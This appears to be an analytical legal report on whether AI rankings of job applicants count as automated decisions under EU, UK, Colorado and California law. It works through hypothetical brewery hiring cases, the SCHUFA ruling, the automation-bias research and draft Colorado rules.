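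The European Parliament has not yet decided whether AI development can count as research. According to Wyber, some members want the law to confirm that developing and testing AI can be research if it meets the general conditions, while others want to exclude AI development. The two members leading the work have also proposed opposing definitions of research. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous research in the public interest.

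The omnibus deals separately with the legal ground for AI training. The Commission proposed an Article 88c, now Article 88bis in the Council's text, which would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. Many developers already do this, although its legality has been disputed (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Companies would not need consent, but they would still have to balance their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The Council also specified that safeguards and the right to object apply to processing for AI whatever its legal ground.

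The privacy group noyb is much more critical of the clause. Its *AI* (2026) says the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and open up decades of old chats and posts. The group considers the Council's safeguards empty because they repeat existing duties.

Noyb has a point about the safeguards, but "automatically lawful" is an overstatement if the balancing test remains. Even with a legal ground, a social network that collected posts to show them to users' friends would have to explain why training a model on them was compatible with that purpose. The same issue arose when Meta trained its models on users' public posts. Noyb's worry becomes more serious if commercial AI training counts as research, because the network could then skip the compatibility test as well.

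Neither change is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position in October 2026, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that its political groups were still far apart in October. For the integrator, the definition of research matters more than the new legal ground. If a broad version passes, the integrator could try to present improving its filter as research and reuse the brewery's hiring outcomes without a compatibility test. Under Kaljurand's version, it would still have to justify the reuse on all five factors.

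## When is a model's output an automated decision under European law?

An employer that ranks job applicants with a model has to follow the GDPR's general rules. If Article 22, the rule on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, also applies, the employer needs one of the article's three exceptions and usually has to give the applicants a way to challenge the result. Nobody at the brewery read most of the 60 CVs, but it is still uncertain whether Article 22 protects those applicants, and against which company.

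### The elements and the exceptions

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention. E-recruiting meant software built to sort applicants when the GDPR was adopted in 2016.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's privacy regulators issued in 2018, and that the EDPB has endorsed, human review takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. Without these conditions, employers could probably avoid Article 22 easily, since almost every process involves a person.

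A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority refuses a benefit. The guidelines count denying someone an employment opportunity as similarly significant. An applicant who gets no interview cannot get the job, so this element is fairly easy to establish in the hiring cases.

The brewery would have to rely on the contract exception or the consent exception. The first applies only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller. The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without an automated sift. The brewery received 60, which the manager could read in a day. Consent is also a weak ground, because an applicant who expects to be rejected for refusing does not consent freely. If Article 22 applies to the ranking,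 the brewery has probably broken it.

An employer that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Whatever its ground, the employer may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A simple filter that checks years of experience ignores any such data in a CV, but a language model processes the whole text, so the brewery would struggle to show that the sensitive details did not affect the decision.

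### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet future payments. When the woman asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

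The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The scoring would then be a preparatory step outside Article 22, so the borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank could not give one either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

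The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. The article uses the word "right", which dates from the Commission's 1990 draft, but on this reading it works more like the French ban of 1978. This helps the brewery's applicants, who do not know that software ranked them and so could not have objected.

### Did the model developer decide?

In the pasted-CVs case, one company's software evaluates people and another company follows the evaluation almost completely. Read literally, the *SCHUFA* ruling means that the developer makes a decision about applicants it has never heard of. The developer would say that it only supplied a text, but SCHUFA said much the same about its score and lost. The Court considered how heavily the bank relied on the score, not whether SCHUFA knew what a particular bank would do.

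The Court's concern about a gap in protection supports this reading. The brewery cannot explain why the model ranked one applicant above another, whereas the developer could at least test the model. If the ranking is only a preparatory step, a rejected applicant can question only the brewery, which knows less about the ranking than the developer does.

The developer has no contract with the applicants, no consent from them and no law that authorises the ranking, so it would break Article 22 whenever an employer followed such a list closely. It could not offer applicants a human review, because it would know nothing about the vacancy. To stay within the law, it would have to search its customers' chats for rankings or train the model to refuse them. Refusal is more plausible because the developer's acceptable use policy already forbids assessing applicants. But whether the developer had broken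 the law would still depend on how closely each customer followed the output, which the developer cannot see.

The narrow reading ties the Court's answer to the question it was asked, which concerned a credit agency that calculates a probability of repayment and sends it to a third party. SCHUFA gathered the data on its own account, chose the formula and sold the score for use in decisions about contracts, but the developer did none of this for the brewery's applicants.

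The GDPR's roles also support this reading. Article 22 imposes its duties on controllers, and SCHUFA was clearly one. Under the brewery's contract, the brewery is the controller and the developer is its processor. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes both, so no third party receives the ranking when the assistant returns it to the brewery. The developer could have made the decision only if a regulator first found it to be a controller or joint controller, which the ICO's approach to AI services might allow. The argument is weaker if the manager used a personal account, because there would be no processor contract, but the developer's own purpose would still be training its model, not hiring.

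On the narrow reading, the applicants must rely on Article 22 against the brewery, and the brewery will answer that its manager decided. The manager did look at the list, invite six people and glance at a few other CVs, but Article 22 protects each person separately. For about 50 applicants, the manager only applied a cutoff after sixth place, much like a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score. The manager did not consider the relevant data about them, so under the 2018 guidelines their rejections rested solely on the ranking. The few whose CVs the manager glanced at have a less certain claim, and the six who got interviews have no refusal to challenge at this stage.

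This reading, in which the brewery made automated decisions about most of its applicants and the developer made none, seems to fit the GDPR best. It does not fully close the gap that worried the Court, because the brewery still has to account for a ranking it cannot explain.

The screening product is much closer to *SCHUFA*. The integrator built the filter to score applicants, set the pass mark of 60 and knows that employers use the score to choose which CVs to read. If the integrator is a joint controller, the ruling applies to it with little adjustment. If it is only a processor, as its contract says, the brewery alone is responsible for the rejections in the second folder.

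### What an applicant may ask to have explained

In February 2025 the Court decided how much a company must reveal about an automated decision (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

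The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

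With a language model, it is hard to say which principles the company "actually applied". The assistant gave a sentence of reasons for each applicant, but the model generated those sentences the same way it generates any other text, and they may not reflect what produced the ranking. If the brewery simply forwarded them, the applicants might get a plausible but wrong explanation.

The Court's idea of comparing results is more practical because nobody has to look inside the model. The brewery could remove the year lost to illness from a CV, run the ranking again and see whether the applicant moved up. It would have to repeat the test several times because these systems can give the same CV different scores, as Privacy International found on the recruitment platforms it tested. The test also only works if the brewery has kept the prompt and the developer still offers the same version of the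 model.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that Article 22 covers, so an employer avoids much of the duty to explain if it can show that a person genuinely made the decision. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation may still apply.

### Does a human reviewer change anything?

An employer can take its hiring outside Article 22 by having every application properly reviewed by someone with the power to overrule the software. How much this helps applicants depends on how reviewers behave after seeing the software's ranking.

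People tend to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers documented this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation long before language models existed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists many causes, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, screen design and whether the reviewer has to answer for the outcome. The software's maker controls the screen design and the employer controls the workload, so neither can remove the bias alone.

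In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan tested the effect on hiring by having 528 people choose between candidates, with or without help from a simulated AI. Participants who worked alone, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants were free to disagree but mostly did not, and they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. This was an online experiment, and the participants were not recruiters filling a vacancy, so the figure may not carry over to a real HR office.

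Other results are less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments with more than 2,800 participants, one of them with civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. Reviewers might still defer to a software ranking as much as they would to a colleague's.

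Employers can also encourage people to check AI output more carefully. *Check the Box!* (2023), by Kupfer and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people preselected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those warned about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with better choices. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect, although such a reminder is easier to write into a company policy.

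It is hard to prove afterwards that a reviewer merely followed the software. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely shows automation bias, and that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased result would have been. In hiring, people may disagree about what that result is. Suppose a software provider treats a selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's, and the employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but the employer may still judge it fair.

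They suggest that experts could instead examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps. If the brewery's chat history showed a ranking at 10:00 and the office sent the refusals at 10:15, one could conclude from the timing alone that the manager had not weighed 60 CVs. A record of how often reviewers departed from the ranking would also help, though it can mislead, because a reviewer who agrees with a good ranking may have thought about it carefully. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias can push people into discounting sound output.

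The research therefore supports the regulators' demand for a real review, but it also suggests that the authority and competence the guidelines call for are not enough. A competent recruiter with the power to overrule the filter may still never do so if the score appears at the top of the page and there are 40 more CVs to review.

### A refusal made of many small steps

The hiring agent sent 57 refusals, although its log contains no "reject" entry. Most of its steps, taken individually, have no significant effect on anyone. Comparing applicants changes nothing by itself, and a calendar entry directly concerns only the person invited.

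*SCHUFA* makes it difficult to split the process up in this way. The Court read "decision" broadly, to include a number of acts that can affect a person in different ways, and held that a calculation can fall under the rule even when another company takes the last step. It seems more sensible to start from the refusal and ask which steps led to it, and whether anyone with the power to change the outcome considered this applicant at any of them.

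No person decided to refuse the 57 applicants. The HR director wrote one instruction at the start, which set the goal but did not mention any of them. Their refusals look like automated decisions, perhaps more clearly than those in the pasted-CVs case, where the manager at least saw the list. The director then met the four people the agent had chosen and hired one, so a human refused the other three.

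The agent also looked up people on the networking site and passed over most of them. They had not applied, so a court would probably find that the agent had not refused them anything. They may still have lost a chance at the job, and they are the least likely of everyone affected to find out.

The brewery could have the agent ask for approval before it sends the refusals. But if the director approves all 57 with one click, the log will include a human step even though the director hasn't considered any applicant. It would be more useful for the agent to ask before it fills the interview slots, with the applications open in front of the director. This would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

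### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new articles, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This partly overlaps with *SCHUFA*, but it does not treat the company that calculated a score as having made the decision. The more an employer relies on the score, the harder it is to claim that its staff were meaningfully involved.

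UK law also regulates automated decisions less strictly. A company may now make them on most of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, provided it informs the person, lets them make representations and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data. A British brewery could therefore let software reject job applicants if it offered these safeguards, but it would face the tighter restrictions for CVs that mention an illness or a trade union post.

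In the EU, an employer whose ranking of applicants counts as an automated decision has usually broken the law, so employers have a strong reason to add a nominal reviewer. A British employer has less reason to do so, since it can admit that the decision was automated and offer a review afterwards. However, applicants have to request that review, and many will not. The UK government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a minister could in principle decide whether a glance at a ranking is enough.

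### The omnibus clause

The European Commission's data omnibus would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a rule that a decision may be based solely on automated processing only where one of the same three grounds applies. The Council of the EU reprinted this text in its February 2026 draft. EDRi objected that it turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Both versions logically allow the same decisions, but the change could still matter in doubtful cases because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

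The second change concerned the contract ground and would have made a larger practical difference. It would have allowed automation to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. The controller would only have had to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This would have made necessity a weak requirement. An employer always has to choose somebody before it can sign an employment contract, so the brewery could argue that it was free to let software make the choice, even though the manager could have read 60 CVs in a day. EDRi expects that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit.

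The argument for some clarification is reasonable. An online lender could in theory hire enough staff to read every application, so on a strict reading it can never be sure that automation is necessary, even if its customers want an answer within seconds. But this argument supports a rule about small online loans, and it applies much less to filling a job that takes weeks.

According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the member states' first compromise, in February, dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), goes back to the wording of a right. But its recital appears to restore part of the proposal, the point that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could decide. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association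 AAVIT, reports that the Council then took the file off its agenda because Germany and seven other states wanted more time, which delayed agreement until October.

The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions from the civil liberties committee's earlier draft. If the Council's June wording survived into its October text, the two institutions will have to negotiate over the contract ground. Until they change the law, the brewery would have to show that it needed software to process 60 applications.

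## How do Colorado and California decide whether a chatbot is decision-making technology?

In the EU, the brewery's case depends on whether a person really made the hiring decision. Colorado and California address a similar question earlier, in their definitions of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). If a chat assistant falls outside a state's definition, rejected applicants there have none of the rights that come with ADMT. Both states' rules become binding on 1 January 2027.

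### Three thresholds

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have covered any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. It defined "substantial factor" more broadly than the phrase suggests. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), a committee amendment to the bill, describes a factor that "assists in making, and is capable of altering the outcome of," the decision, and the enacted text kept both elements. A ranking that a manager read and then ignored could have met this test, because it was capable of changing the result.

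Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the replacement bill, the Senate passed the new act by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, among other requirements, as summarised in the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Most of the remaining requirements are duties to inform people.

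Under the 2026 act, ADMT is technology that processes personal data and generates output that somebody uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. If somebody uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, it becomes "covered" ADMT and the duties apply. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial or clerical uses don't count. A ranking that the manager ignored no longer meets the test, because it didn't affect the outcome.

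California's regulations, made under the state's privacy act, set a much higher bar. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the technology must process personal information and replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in a listed field such as hiring. Technology does this when a business uses its output to make the decision without human involvement. A human is involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision on that basis.

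California's earlier drafts were broader than the final text. A 2023 draft covered technology that merely facilitated a human decision. The version the state's privacy agency formally proposed in November 2024 covered technology that substantially facilitated one, meaning its output was a key factor. The agency dropped the facilitation language in 2025. A recruiter who reads every CV but relies mainly on a score would have been using ADMT under the 2024 wording but is not under the final text.

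Suppose a recruiter reads every CV and gives a software score the same weight as each of four other factors. Colorado's 2024 act would have covered the software. The 2026 act probably covers it if the score changed the result, because a fifth of the weight is more than trivial. California's rules do not cover it, because the recruiter analysed the CVs and could have decided otherwise. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, calls Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's and has asked Colorado to tighten it.

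Colorado's act also reaches smaller organisations, because it sets no revenue or data thresholds and includes non-profits. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of at least roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small brewery would therefore be outside California's rules whatever its manager did.

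### Colorado's exclusion for chatbots

Colorado's lower threshold does not cover every chatbot, because the act's definition of ADMT excludes several kinds of tool. It leaves out calculators, databases and spell-checkers, as well as spreadsheets, if they require human analysis and use no machine learning or large language models. A manager who ranked the 60 applicants with a spreadsheet formula would probably owe them nothing under the act, even if the formula were crude.

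The definition also excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The brewery could rely on this exclusion if the manager had asked the assistant for a short summary of each CV and then read all 60 summaries, but a ranking goes beyond it. The line is not always clear, because a summary can contain a judgement. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published with draft rules on 11 August, treats any opinion, characterisation or "non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so a summary that called an applicant underqualified would contain an inference.

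A separate exclusion covers technology, such as a chatbot, that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The technology qualifies if nobody contracts for, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in such a decision. A workplace assistant can qualify, since the act counts employees as consumers.

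The 2024 act had a similar exclusion, but a chatbot lost it if it actually became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 act has no such condition. Whether an applicant has any rights may now depend on the supplier's marketing and terms of use, which the applicant has probably never seen.

If the brewery in the pasted-CVs case were in Colorado, the developer's policy might be too narrow. It forbids using the assistant to assess job applicants, but consequential decisions also include those on loans, housing, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. If the policy has to rule out all of them, it fails. A developer can fix this by adding a sentence to its terms. The act does not require the developer to enforce the policy or check that anyone has read it.

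The condition about marketing and intention is harder to apply because it refers to what is "intended by a person" without saying which person. If anybody's intention counts, the exclusion stopped applying when the manager asked for the ranking. The exclusion would then have little effect, since a tool that nobody means to use in a consequential decision will rarely influence one. A court might therefore read the condition as applying only to suppliers. But customers also sign contracts and configure software. If the manager had saved instructions in the assistant for ranking applicants, it would be hard to argue that no person had configured it for hiring.

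If only the supplier's conduct counts, the result is hard to defend. The manager rejects 54 people, most of them because of the ranking and all in breach of the developer's policy, yet that policy frees the brewery from its duties to them. An employer that bought a product designed for the task would owe the same people notice, an explanation and the chance of a human review. Colorado's anti-discrimination law would still apply to both employers, but an applicant who doesn't know about the ranking is unlikely to suspect discrimination.

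The developer's website may determine the outcome for the brewery. It lists human resources among the assistant's uses, which could mean drafting job adverts or selecting staff. If the website advertised the assistant for shortlisting candidates, the exclusion would almost certainly no longer apply. Because the exclusion covers the technology as a whole, advertising that one use might also end it for a landlord who used the same assistant to choose tenants.

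### What the developer owes and what the brewery must pass on

If the exclusion does not apply, the assistant is ADMT, and the manager's use makes it covered ADMT. The company that trained it then fits the act's definition of a developer, which includes anyone who offers a covered ADMT commercially. On a literal reading, one manager using the assistant on 60 CVs in an afternoon is enough to make the company a developer.

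The status brings few duties. Section 1702 requires developers to give deploying organisations a statement of the tool's intended and inappropriate uses, its known limitations, the categories of data used to train it (as far as the developer knows them), and instructions for monitoring and human review. Subsection (3) limits this duty to developers that marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the tool to materially influence consequential decisions. Subsection (5) extends it to developers that learn of such use, but only if the use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. The manager's ranking breached the contract, so the developer would not owe the brewery this information even if it learned of the ranking, unless its HR marketing counts as marketing for hiring decisions.

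The act also excludes a company from its definition of a developer if someone else built the company's component into a covered ADMT without the company's actual knowledge. This doesn't help the developer in the pasted-CVs case, because the brewery used the assistant as a finished product and didn't build it into anything. Given subsection (3), the developer hardly needs this exclusion. It hardly needs the chatbot exclusion either, which mainly benefits the employer that ignored the policy.

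The table shows how the answers change with the facts. "Full policy" means one that forbids all consequential decisions.

| Facts | Is the assistant ADMT? | What the developer owes the brewery | What the brewery owes the rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marketing for hiring, full policy, only the supplier's intention counts | No | Nothing | Nothing under the act |
| No marketing for hiring, full policy, the manager's intention counts | Yes | Nothing | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |
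| Marketing for selecting applicants, full policy | Yes | Documentation | The same, with the documentation to draw on |
| No marketing for hiring, policy missing or too narrow | Yes | Probably nothing | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |

Where the brewery has duties, it must tell applicants beforehand that it uses a covered ADMT, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and explain how to get further details, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The brewery must provide these details only as far as the developer has supplied the necessary information. It already knows the assistant's name and that the data came from CVs, so it would lack little besides the version number.

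That allowance does not cover the description of what the technology did. The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require specific principal reasons for the rejection, and referring to the employer's internal standards would not be enough. A deploying organisation would be in breach if it could not explain how the technology influenced the decision or could not accurately give the main reasons. The brewery has only the assistant's one-sentence reasons, which may be wrong. The developer is better placed to investigate but may have no duty to help.

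Under this draft, an employer could hardly use a general chat assistant to rank people lawfully unless the employer could find out why the assistant ranked them as it did. That may be sensible, since an employer that cannot give a reason for rejecting someone should perhaps not use the tool. But this requirement makes the chatbot exclusion even more valuable to employers, because the exclusion removes the duty to explain altogether.

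The brewery can more easily provide human review. A rejected applicant can ask for it, and the brewery must provide it as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Under the August draft, the reviewer should where feasible be someone other than the original decision-maker or their subordinate, and may not use ADMT for the review. Someone in HR would have to read a two-page CV, which the brewery could hardly argue was too expensive. Under the act, the reviewer should also understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and the brewery would again have to get that information from the developer.

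### The same ranking in California

California's threshold is higher, but it may give a clearer answer in the pasted-CVs case. Suppose the brewery is large enough for the rules to apply. For about 50 applicants, the manager looked only at the ranking. The manager had the authority to decide differently but did not analyse any other relevant information, so there was no human involvement and the assistant substantially replaced a human decision. California's definition has no counterpart to Colorado's chatbot exclusion, so the developer's policy makes no difference.

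The brewery would then have missed its first deadline. California requires a business to give notice no later than when it collects the information it plans to process with ADMT, and the brewery collected the CVs before the manager thought of using the assistant. An employer that buys a screening product can put the notice on its careers page, but advance notice is difficult when an employee improvises the use.

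California also requires businesses to offer either an opt-out from ADMT or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer is exempt from this requirement if, when hiring, it uses ADMT solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The maker of a CV filter could test its product and give employers the results, but the manager tried the assistant once, on real applicants, and has no evidence that it works.

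Colorado's test therefore depends first on how people present the tool and what they intend it for, and only then on how much it influenced the decision. California's test depends on what the human reviewer did with each application. This seems easier to apply to a tool that can do almost anything, since nobody has to decide what the tool is for, but it also protects fewer people. If the manager had read all 60 CVs carefully after seeing the ranking, no applicant would have any rights under California's rules, even if the ranking had swayed the manager throughout.

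### The screening product and the midstream developer

The integrator sells its CV filter for ranking applicants, so no exclusion applies. The integrator is a developer and owes full documentation to the brewery, which is the deployer. The model underneath the filter is harder to classify.

The model developer might avoid the act through either of two exclusions. The first covers unknowing component makers, and applies if the developer did not know about the filter. The second covers a company when an unaffiliated person modifies its ADMT in a way that changes the intended use. The integrator arguably did this by wrapping a general model in fixed instructions for scoring CVs, though one could also say that it left the model itself unchanged. An awkward effect of the first exclusion is that a developer may lose it by asking its business customers what they are building.

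The act has only two roles. The attorney general's office asked in its June paper, the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), whether there were "other roles that should be accounted for". The August draft added the "midstream developer", a company that integrates covered ADMT into its own covered ADMT product and provides that product to someone else. If the customer further configures the product before using it, the midstream developer must reasonably obtain the upstream developer's documentation and pass it on. The draft gives the example of a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers who enter their own data. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes this as extending the act's obligations to midstream developers.

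The integrator looks like such a company, but the rule may give the brewery very little. The integrator has to obtain only the documents that the model developer created under the act. If the model developer never marketed its model for consequential decisions, it had no duty to create any. The draft's example also qualifies the duty with the words "to the extent possible". The draft cites section 1704 of the act as the source of these documents, probably by mistake, since the duty to produce them is in section 1702.

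Another weakness of the definition is that it requires the component itself to be covered ADMT. If the model developer's policy forbids consequential decisions and nobody markets or intends the bare model for them, the model might fall under the chatbot exclusion, and the integrator would then not be a midstream developer. The integrator's own intention probably defeats that argument, but only if a customer's intention counts, which is also uncertain in the warehouse manager's case.

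In practice the brewery would get the integrator's account of the filter and perhaps nothing about how the model was trained. Not having the training details may not matter much to a rejected applicant. To explain a score of 52, the brewery needs to know how the filter weighs experience and gaps in employment, and the integrator can test that without the training data. The data would matter more to someone trying to find out why the model was biased.

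Another gap is that the integrator runs the brewery's filter on its own servers, and the act does not explicitly address this arrangement. Colorado's regulators acknowledge this in the August notice, issued within three months of the act's signature. They ask whether the rules should define an "ADMT vendor", whether the vendor should help the deployer answer requests, and whether the vendor's duties should resemble those of a processor under the Colorado Privacy Act. The comparison to a processor suits a hosted filter, because the integrator handles the applicants' data on the brewery's behalf, just as the payroll company does. A duty to help with access requests would work the same way.

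The right to human review may also protect applicants less against a filter than against a chat assistant. In one of the August draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer need only check that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. By analogy, the brewery's reviewer might only confirm that the applicant scored 52 and that the pass mark was 60. The analogy is doubtful, because a credit score is an input that somebody can verify, while the filter's score is the judgement the applicant wants reviewed.

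### When the output matches the outcome

Whether a tool materially influenced a decision depends on what the decision-maker was thinking. The act lets the attorney general address this through presumptions, and the August notice put two versions of the test out for comment.

Under Standard 1, an output was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and the greater importance of other factors did not make it trivial. Under Standard 2, an output was trivial if it was not a "substantial factor", and it might not be one if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The repealed 2024 act also used the phrase "substantial factor", but Standard 2 gave it a much stricter meaning. Standard 2 does not obviously fit the statute. In ordinary English, a score that accounted for a quarter of a decision is more than de minimis, yet Standard 2 could treat it as trivial.

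Under both standards, the regulator would presume material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it or it had screened what the decision-maker saw, and it was consistent with the outcome. To rebut this presumption under Standard 1, an employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, had never seen it, or had applied a documented cutoff such as a minimum grade. Under Standard 2, the employer only had to show that a competent person with authority to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result.

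Standard 2 looks easier for businesses to satisfy. The law firm Fisher Phillips predicted in its summary, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, that the choice of standard would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fell under the act.

The attorney general's office released an interim draft on 6 October. The draft adopts Standard 2 and keeps the presumption, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026). Employers can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, consistently applied cutoffs or other records made at the time.

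In the pasted-CVs case, the presumption would arise for nearly all of the 54 rejected applicants, because the manager saw the ranking and rejected the people at the bottom. The brewery could not rebut the presumption for the roughly 50 whose CVs nobody read. In the screening-product case, the filter determined which CVs the recruiter saw, so the presumption would cover the applicants in the unopened folder. The pass mark of 60 would be a poor defence because it only converts the model's score into a yes or no, unlike a requirement to hold a forklift licence, which people set and can check.

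The act's definition of a consequential decision excludes routine scheduling and the communication of decisions, which make up most of the hiring agent's log. But those exclusions apply only where the activity does not materially influence who is selected. The agent did influence that by choosing which four people got interviews, even if the log records the choice as four calendar entries.

Standard 2 brings Colorado close to California. Both tests require a reviewer who understands the subject, has looked at other information and has the authority to decide. They differ mainly in the burden of proof, because Colorado's presumption leaves the employer to show that the review was real. Neither test deals well with automation bias, which Wilson and colleagues observed in their hiring experiment. Standard 1 rewarded writing down a judgement before looking at the score, the one habit that would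 clearly prevent this bias, whereas Standard 2 accepts a review by someone who already knows the software's recommendation.

### The objections, and the state of the rules

Crenshaw mainly objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies even when a trained recruiter independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so an accurate tool attracts more regulation than an inaccurate one. Crenshaw wants the Department to drop the condition about matching outcomes.

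The statistical point is right, and it is stronger in hiring than elsewhere because most applicants are rejected. If the manager had glanced at the ranking, ignored it and chosen six people on unrelated grounds, about 49 of the 54 rejected applicants would still be in the bottom 54 of the ranking by chance alone. A match between the output and a rejection is therefore very weak evidence that the output influenced the decision.

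The presumption can still be justified because the employer can record how a recruiter reached a decision, while the applicant has no way to find out. An employer that really read the CVs should be able to rebut the presumption easily, especially if its recruiters noted their reasons at the time. The presumption would mainly burden employers that review properly but keep no records, and they would have to change their record-keeping more than how they hire.

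Other business groups want a narrower test. NetChoice, a technology trade association, would require substantial, actual reliance on the output. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, supported a strengthened Standard 2 and asked the Department to recognise that automatically setting cases aside for human review does not materially influence a decision. If the Department accepted that request without qualification, the integrator could keep its filter outside the act by describing the second folder as awaiting human review, even though the recruiter seldom opens it. The exception would be reasonable if the employer had to show that someone had reviewed the folder.

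Crenshaw also objects to how much employers would have to find out from their suppliers. The interim draft would require a deployer to name each source of personal data, including any data broker, and would presume that the deployer knows what data its vendors use. A consumer could also demand the final score, which the Chamber fears would expose proprietary models. The objection about suppliers is partly fair for small employers, which have little power to make a supplier answer. The brewery, however, could meet most of the requirement by naming the applicant as the source, since its filter reads only CVs. An employer using the hiring agent would find this much harder, because the agent searches outside services.

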